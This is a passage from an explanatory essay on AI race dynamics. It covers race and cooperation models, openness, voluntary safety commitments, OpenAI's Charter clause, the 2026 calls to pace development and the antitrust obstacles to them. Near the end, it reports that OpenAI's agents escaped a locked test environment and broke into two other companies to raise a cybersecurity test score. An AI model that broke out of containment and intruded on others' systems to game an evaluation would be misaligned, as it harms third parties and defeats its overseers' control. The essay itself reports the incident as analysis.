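With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. If μ = 1, e = 1 and everyone's capability is public, the average gap falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI followed similar reasoning in 2018 when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, and to assist it instead.

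Their most surprising result is about information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands might cut its precautions when it would have won anyway, and gain only a more dangerous AI. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a clearer reason to take risks. But in the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, full disclosure is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Extra teams usually increase the danger,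 but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

The 2013 paper described AI researchers as close to the ignorant case, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now of companies that compare their systems on public tests every few weeks.

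### How much trust does cooperation need?

In the race model, teams respond to one another but never make agreements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when a company would keep an understanding with its competitors. All three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and other responsible development, so companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else. A company that lets its investment fall below that level defects. The payoffs to one developer are:

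| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | a | b |
| **Developer defects** | c | d |

If the developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

The left side is what the developer can expect from cooperating and the right side is what it can expect from defecting. (The next footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but this version agrees with the table.)

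Let a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Cooperating is then worth 4p and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so the developer should cooperate only if p is above 2/3. Now suppose something reduces the harm of being the only careful company, and b rises to 1. Cooperating is then worth 3p + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. A developer whose p is between 1/2 and 2/3 should now cooperate, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

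Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality:

- **High trust** raises p. A company can earn it by being open about how it makes decisions and what safety work it does.
- **Shared upside** raises a. Customers who pay more for safe products have this effect. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told Conn that cutting corners on safety also cuts innovation, which would be another reason to value a careful industry.
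- **Low exposure** raises b. If companies solve safety problems together, a careful one loses less time to a careless one.
- **Low advantage** lowers c, as fines and legal liability do.
- **Shared downside** lowers d. A company that expects a reckless industry to end in accidents and lost customers has more reason to avoid one.

Musk's remark about being crushed is a claim about b. Even if he had been willing to cooperate with a company he trusted, the remark would still explain why he wouldn't go first.

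In this example, a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate does best to cooperate too, because a is greater than c. If the two values are swapped, so that a = 3 and c = 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer then does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. Trust doesn't help, because a rival that can be trusted to cooperate is easier to exploit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the game to people who want their country to race, and disputes their payoffs. It argues that they overestimate the prize and leave out much of the risk, and that racing also makes the opponent more likely to race.

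Whether rival developers cooperate depends heavily on which game they are in, and nobody can observe the payoffs directly. Askell and colleagues point out that companies usually meet again, so one that cheats today may lose its rivals' cooperation later. Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to the first example. But they also note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once. A company that expects its next system to decide the race has little reason to protect its reputation for later rounds.

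Outside penalties can also encourage developers to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine worth 2 on every defector would lower c from 4 to 2 and d from 2 to 0, making cooperation the better choice at any level of trust above zero. Askell and colleagues similarly explain why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Some industries have tried to penalize their own members, but a statement of principles includes no penalties. The theory behind developer coordination is therefore also a fairly strong argument for law, at least if the real payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

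Askell and colleagues cite the Asilomar Principles as an example of how developers can learn that others share their concerns, which raises the probability they assign to others cooperating. A company that visibly trusts another also gives it a reason to trust in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. However, signing a statement is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that plans to defect can sign just as easily. A sacrifice that only a sincere company would be willing to make would be more convincing.

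### Openness can build trust and tighten the race

A developer could use openness to signal that it is willing to cooperate, since openness requires a sacrifice and rivals can see it. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, found that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about.

Publishing source code and scientific results is the most worrying kind of openness in the long run. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but in a tight race the delay may let a less careful developer get ahead. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe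 one. Having more teams near the front also raises the chance that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Developers also have good reasons to publish. Open code makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepted that openness would spread power more widely, but thought that losing room for caution probably mattered more to someone trying to avoid a permanent catastrophe.

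Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else. If a shared technique makes precautions easier to take, a team gains less by skipping them. Outsiders may also be particularly useful in checking safety, because developers get plenty of feedback on whether their system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

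Bostrom also generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, because a rival that can see what a project intends to do with AGI may be less afraid of losing to it. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, but he cited the race model as a reason to think it could also make developers less careful.

Bostrom saw a difficulty with one possible way around the problem, which is to publish freely while AGI is distant and stop when the race becomes close. A policy that a developer can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI", and rivals would expect the developer to stop sharing just when sharing became valuable. Askell and colleagues preferred to increase openness gradually, with each side revealing a little more after the other has done so. This limits what either side can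 lose at any one step, but it takes time and assumes that both will still want to take the next step.

So the three parts of the package, trust, openness and the common good, can work against one another. A leader who is ahead by 0.4 and faces a rival with e = 1 accepts a 60% chance of disaster. A believable promise to share the benefits might halve e and lower the chance to 20%. But if the leader shows its good faith by publishing its research, and this halves its lead to 0.2, then s = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60% again. If publication shrinks the lead to 0.1, the chance is 80%, which is worse than with no promise and no publication. In this model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

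Sharing the proceeds while keeping the algorithms private would therefore make sense. Bostrom suggested that competitors could own stock in one another, which would give the loser a stake in the winner's success without helping it catch up. This would also be harder to reverse than a publication policy. But it would do less for people outside the industry, who own no stock and whom the common-good commitment was mainly supposed to benefit.

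A leader might also share technology in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader passes on other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses something by breaking it. A leader that publishes everything, by contrast, has nothing left to withhold if the other side cheats. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the pact prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

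Askell and colleagues recommend openness and Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but their claims mostly concern different kinds of information. Trust requires evidence of conduct, such as whether a company finished its safety tests, while the danger comes from knowing how close everyone is to winning. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a detailed account of the tests on a new system usually reveals what the system can do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

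### How well do the assumptions hold?

Both models describe a small number of teams that know who their competitors are. Cooperation quickly gets harder as the number of teams grows. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that each rival will cooperate, the rivals decide independently, and one defector is enough to ruin the arrangement. The chance that all the rivals cooperate is about 73% with three rivals, which is above the two-thirds threshold in the example, and about 66% with four, just below it. Unknown competitors are a further problem because a developer can't reassure them or learn what they intend. Participants at an October 2017 workshop in Tokyo, described by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the AI company GoodAI, asked how anyone could guarantee safety if such actors existed, and did not have an answer.

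Both models also assume a large reward for coming first. Askell and colleagues admit this may be wrong. Late entrants to a market can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being early. Companies may also have to keep competing for the lead for as long as the industry lasts, with no final winner. That would weaken the argument for rushing, although a company with a small lead would still feel pressure to hurry. The participants in Tokyo hoped to change the reward so that it would be "okay to come second".

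Cooperation also depends on how long the race is expected to last. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a mathematical model of populations of developers that imitate whichever strategies do well. When a developer can win soon, those that ignore safety take over, even if others reward careful rivals and retaliate against careless ones. When the prize is far off, this reciprocity keeps most developers working safely, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. If this is right, voluntary cooperation would be most likely to fail in the final years, when the systems are most dangerous. A good record of cooperation in the early years, when little is at stake, would therefore be poor evidence about what will happen later.

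The assumption about safety effort is probably the weakest. In the race model, s is a number that the team chooses and knows. Real developers can't measure the chance that their system will cause a disaster, and may leave too small a safety margin without realising. Askell and colleagues make the same criticism of their own table, noting that investment in safety comes in degrees, that companies may defect without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether a competitor is keeping its word. If a company can't tell cooperation from defection, it can't reward one or punish the other, and it loses much of the benefit of repeated dealings. Askell and colleagues also note that some governments have given a similar reason for refusing strict rules on autonomous weapons. Bostrom suggested that a neutral third party might follow each developer's progress, but this would help only if the third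 party could recognise unsafe work.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team loses everything in a disaster. That is reasonable for human extinction but not for smaller accidents, which may harm people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to very large harms. The leading team in their model takes every precaution once its rival has no enmity, but a real company in that position might still take risks at other people's expense.

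Finally, the second team in the race model can only cut its precautions or accept defeat, whereas a government can also attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. The organisers often saw careful safety programmes come to nothing because a state that was falling behind started a conflict before its adversary could deploy a decisive system. A large Δ makes the leader safe in the formula, but in these games it could provoke an attack. Players also tended to portray AI companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government. Players are not risking a real war, so the games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but they do show an option that the equations leave out. The risk of attack is another argument for reducing enmity, since a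 state that expects to live comfortably with a rival's AGI has less reason to start a conflict.

### Talking about a race can help to start one

Enmity and trust depend partly on beliefs, which people can change by talking. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous whether or not a race was under way, because it might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They asked what researchers could do about this and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared a prize sponsored by the industry's own Partnership on AI at a conference on AI and ethics that year.

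In the race model, harm could come about if a speaker persuades the second team that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Enmity, e, then rises, and the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. In the example with a lead of 0.4, a rise in e from 0.5 to 1 triples the chance of disaster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A developer that believed this would have an enmity close to 1 or perhaps above it. An enmity above 1 would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's success, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their paper. Calling a rival's victory a catastrophe also lowers p, because few people expect an enemy to keep a promise.

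*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) extends the warning to laboratories. People who think in terms of winning and losing come to see ethical considerations as obstacles and talk less to researchers in other groups. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same pattern in politics. It quotes the US senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to outrace China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If such arguments succeed, they remove the fines and liability that could have made cooperation worthwhile for companies that don't trust one another.

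By 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh was going further, calling the story of a contest between the United States and China for decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction", in words quoted by Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article is not independent support, because its writer had worked with him on a longer paper on the subject, but it does cite evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading applications through the economy and never mentions AGI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as it would probably have to do to build AGI at scale. American companies have cited China when opposing regulation and when asking for public money. As early as 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded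 that this was a sales pitch.

The evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to build AGI is stronger than the evidence that China has no interest in it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's March 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. A government could also change its plans without announcing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that China may not be racing now, but argues that it could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. A remark at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai suggests how this might happen. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

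Changing the language would not end the competition between companies, however. They were competing for staff, customers and investment before anyone called it a race, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition among companies for a small pool of talented researchers. Calmer language might keep e from rising between countries, but it would have much less effect on the value of c to a company that can win the market by releasing its product first.

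## Did developers keep their promises to cooperate?

AI companies have mostly kept their promises to meet, publish documents and share research on safety. They have been less reliable about promises to limit their own work. Those promises were vague from the start, and some companies weakened them as competition grew. By 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories wanted governments to help set limits that the companies had not agreed on among themselves.

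### From the Partnership on AI to the Seoul commitments

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, a few months before the Asilomar meeting. Its members endorsed tenets that included building a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. The tenets didn't require any particular safety measure. The Partnership brought companies together with universities and campaign groups, and it did useful work, such as supporting a public database of AI incidents. But Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership was changing how the companies behaved. That was one member's opinion, and such influence is hard to see from outside, but the Partnership didn't audit its members, so it had little evidence to offer in reply.

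In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a narrower body for companies that build the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members promised to develop good safety practices and share information about risks. They set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Bostrom had welcomed this kind of openness. The Forum has no authority over whether a member trains or releases a model.

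The Forum's founders had also just made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, along with three other companies, and more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so a zero does not prove poor security, but it does mean that rivals could not tell whether the company was keeping its word.

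The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

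By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of about twenty signatories. It was harder to establish whether the twelve were following their frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but had not published details of the model's safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

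The governments that had collected the promises might have pressed developers to keep them, but the largest, the United States, had lost interest. At the Paris summit, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) approvingly recalled a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

Some companies then made their restraint depend on their competitors' restraint. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. It said that stopping made little sense while competitors continued. In Askell and colleagues'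 terms, both companies were worried about b, the payoff to a developer that cooperates while its rival defects. A company that makes a conditional promise is at least honest about this problem, and it may find the promise easier to keep than an absolute one. But if every company reserves the right to match the least careful, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

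OpenAI made the most ambitious promise, and one of the earliest, in its Charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

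In the race model, OpenAI's promise would let a leader with no other close rival take every precaution, because OpenAI would drop out and help. To slow down because of the promise, though, the leader would have to be confident that OpenAI would apply it, and almost every term leaves room for doubt.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how autonomous the systems must be or whether physical work counts. Applying the clause also requires a forecast about a competitor's unpublished research, and well-informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The condition "before we do" is a bigger problem. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 70% chance. The rival would meet the numerical threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably say that it was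 ahead and keep competing. The clause might therefore never apply when two teams are level, which is the most dangerous case in the race model.

The rival would also have to be safety-conscious and share the right values, but the Charter does not specify whose values count or who decides. OpenAI would presumably decide, at a moment when a "yes" would mean its staff and investors giving up what they had worked for. OpenAI did promise to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, but it described no procedure for this case. If it decided that the leader was careless, it could keep racing. That is defensible, since nobody should help a reckless project finish sooner. But rivals tend to have low opinions of each other, and OpenAI could cancel its promise on the basis of such an opinion alone.

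Some of this vagueness was unavoidable in 2018, when nobody knew what a system close to AGI would look like, and a precise test might have become outdated. OpenAI, which never publicly invoked the clause, could still have appointed an outside panel to make the judgement or promised to publish its reasoning.

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop competing, an omission Desmarais pointed out after comparing the two texts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026). Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the emphasis had moved from long-term safety to AI's current effects on society.

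Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for leaving the clause out and did not mention the Charter. The closest he came to an explanation was a general statement that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and had to update its positions as it learned more. He also contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. In a blog post that month, which Desmarais quoted, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring".

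These remarks suggest a possible reason. The Charter clause assumes that one project will get to AGI first and that the others should help it do so safely. Someone who mainly fears that a single group will control AGI would not want to help the leading project get there. This explanation is a reconstruction, and OpenAI has not offered it. The reason may also be commercial. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by September OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion, and a promise to stop competing is awkward to explain to investors.

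The new principles contain a passage loosely similar to the clause. In it, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before "proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old promise because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but it is an expectation and does not commit OpenAI to any specific action.

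The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause intact, on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. Its introduction still described it as the principles that OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. So OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, but it had published a second statement of its principles without the promise and left readers to work out which statement applied. A competitor deciding whether it could safely slow down would be unwise to rely on the Charter.

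### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its own training, and Altman said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

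A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. When Willison (2026) wrote about the statement a few days later, it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were worried that AI would soon speed up its own development, and they wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company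 and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

Some legislators wanted the companies to act first. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together. The lawmakers thought that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

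On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up both ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research, and because a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators check their safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei thought parts of the second would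 need government support because of antitrust law.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the same day. According to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join an "AI OPEC", a reference to the oil exporters' cartel. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed Trump's own voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates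 no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", as Basu reported. The accord resembles the earlier commitments but gives more detail about who checks whom. It sets no limit on the speed of development.

On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training and require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

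The proposal had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis, because if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leaked draft of an Anthropic bill had also put the company on the defensive in October, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

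But the details of the November plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect it from lawsuits if it followed the rules. Amodei opposed both, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Large companies may still be able to afford compliance more easily than small ones, which is a reason to apply the rules only to the most powerful models.

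Whatever their motives, Amodei and the employees had moved away from the Asilomar model of 2017, in which the signatories asked developers to cooperate with one another. In 2026 they asked the government to help developers cooperate, or to require it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected more interest in regulation once Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January, but thought the White House might resist.

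### What competitors may legally agree on

American antitrust law gave the companies another reason to turn to the government. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a worthy purpose does not exempt an agreement. In the leading case on safety, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for buyers, including on quality and safety, and defendants could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

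Amodei's case for pacing looks uncomfortably similar, since he argues that competition makes developers careless. An agreement to use the same test for dangerous capabilities might survive a legal challenge, because it leaves companies free to compete and may help customers compare products. An agreement to release models later, or to improve them more slowly, is much closer to what the Court condemned. OpenAI's Charter clause would have faced the same difficulty, because an agreement between two competitors that one will leave the market is hard to justify legally, even if the one that leaves is acting for the benefit of humanity.

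The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers across the country, and they built the complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

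The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, which may be difficult. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not obviously agreed to anything, particularly when nobody named a speed or a date. But the risk of such suits may still discourage companies from naming a speed or a date, which would be the next step.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws, because they could use the exemption to collude. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the waiver request a "ruse".

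Antitrust specialists mostly took a position between these two. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thought companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested (in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

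Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or report incidents to each other. It would help less with a joint speed limit, because even if regulators promise not to sue, private plaintiffs still can, and those who win can collect three times their losses. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even one that reduces competition, and under American law this is much safer than agreeing on a limit themselves. The subscribers told the court that they did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

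### Chinese developers and open weights

Nearly all these agreements were between American companies or dominated by them. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the White House accord had Chinese members. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 but left in 2020. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but it was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) listed employers for the July statement that were all American or American-owned.

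In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These overlapped with the Western commitments in areas such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and being open about safety. But they were made to a different body, and an American company considering a slowdown could not tell from them how a Chinese competitor would respond.

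Some of the separation was deliberate. The second step of Amodei's September plan covers only companies in democratic countries, and the third leaves China to governments. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. He later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not restrain AI development in either country.

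The race model suggests why the absence of Chinese developers matters. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors and together delay their next models by six. If the Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead falls to three months, and the Americans have less room for caution in the next round. A slowdown by only some competitors can therefore use up the lead that made it possible. Amodei answered that the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls would protect it. He may be right about a short delay, but the controls may also deepen hostility between the two countries, which would make the race more dangerous.

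A pact among a few developers of closed models would also not bind the people who use and adapt open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model, modify it or remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released many of their models this way. The pact could still slow the growth of the abilities that others copy.

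American companies also disagreed about whether to publish model weights. In July 2026 supporters of open models published a letter defending them as part of a tradition, going back to open-source software, of building on existing technology. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. If companies that signed a slowdown agreement could not agree on whether to publish weights, they would have trouble deciding which releases to delay.

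### Were the voluntary commitments worth making?

Critics can point out that none of the promises carried a penalty, and that companies revised the most demanding ones when they became inconvenient. In May 2026 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the Asilomar meeting, said in a statement that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Two months later OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents. They happened even though OpenAI had joined the Partnership on AI, helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, signed the Seoul commitments and scored best in the review of the White House promises. This was a single company's failure, but Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe ones across the industry, including at Anthropic.

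Defenders of the commitments can answer that voluntary practices gave legislators examples to draw on. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. This is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised a year earlier. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, asks for a similar framework. Lawmakers could read the frameworks that companies had already written, and those companies could not easily claim that writing one was impossible. Amodei also argued that good practices spread without any law. When Anthropic's recruits told the companies they had turned down that a responsible practice was the reason, he wrote, those companies became much more interested in it. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds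 up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's racing encourages its competitors to race too, and that a company can also set a good example from second place.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the commitments. European legislators were working on AI rules well before the Seoul summit and might have written similar ones anyway. Laws based on the industry's frameworks may also have adopted the thresholds the industry chose. Still, the defenders have the stronger case on testing, reporting and publishing, where companies developed methods that governments could later require.

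Developers have done much less on restraint. OpenAI did pause in July, but the pause was temporary and came after the agents had broken into other companies' systems. No leading developer is known to have stood aside for a safer rival, and the companies never agreed on a common limit on how fast they would develop AI. If Congress takes up the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, it will have no working example from the industry to copy.

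## What would inspectors have to check under each model?

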